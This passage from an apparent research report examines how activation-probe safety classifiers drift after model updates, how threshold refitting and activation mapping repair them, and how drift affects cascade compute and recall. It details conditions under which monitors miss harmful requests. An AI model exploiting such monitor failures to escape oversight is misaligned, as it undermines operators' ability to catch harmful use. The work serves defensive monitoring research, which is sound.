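A new threshold also cannot repair a probe that has become worse at ranking prompts. Varshney (2026) tested this on constructed scores in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large uniform shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the difference between the two classes had weakened. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset the threshold after fine-tuning had compromised a model. This raised the average of recall and specificity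 from 60% to 71%, but made some cases worse. The reset used only 100 benign prompts, and the resulting false-positive rates ranged from 4% to 9% against a target of 5%.

Duan instead repairs the probe's input, using unlabeled prompts to learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 stale cases in Duan's test. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of the map, one left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase tests, and the other did so in six. An operator using this repair therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate and may have to reset the threshold.

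### What drift would do to a cascade

Shire and Kim tested single probes, so any effect on a cascade is an inference from their results. Suppose a first-stage probe screens a million requests, almost all of them benign, and escalates 1% to the second stage, which then checks 10,000. If an update raises the probe's false-positive rate to 15%, the second stage has to check 150,000, fifteen times as many. If the probe uses 1% as much compute per request as the second stage, the cascade's total compute rises from 2% to 16% of what running the second stage on every request would use. A second stage built for three times its normal load could handle only a fifth of the new load. The remaining requests would have to wait, be blocked or go through unchecked.

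Most cascades escalate more than 1%, which reduces the relative increase but not the absolute increase. With a threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the same Mistral update multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.2, to about 26%. The cascade's total would rise from 6% to 27%.

Whether users would see more wrongful blocks depends on how the cascade makes its final decision. If the second stage alone decides, it can still clear the extra benign requests that the first stage flags. In a cascade with two thresholds, such as Google's research cascade, the probe would flag some benign requests without a second check because their scores would cross the upper threshold. In Anthropic's production design, the probe has 55% of the weight, so a rise of 2 in its score would add 1.1 to the final score.

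A downward shift is more dangerous because the cascade misses more harmful requests while using less compute. In the Mistral update from v0.1 to v0.2, the probe's recall fell from 74% to 37%. If the second stage caught 95% of the harmful requests it received, system recall would fall from 70% to 35%. The probe would escalate about 550 benign requests per million, down from 10,000.

These figures apply only if the operator keeps the old threshold. Shire and Kim do not claim that this happens in any deployed system, and OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

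A sudden change in the escalation rate after an update is a useful warning, but the rate also changes when users start asking different questions. An operator can avoid that ambiguity by scoring the same stored prompts with both versions of the model, even before the new version receives any traffic. Including known harmful prompts would also reveal a fall in recall.
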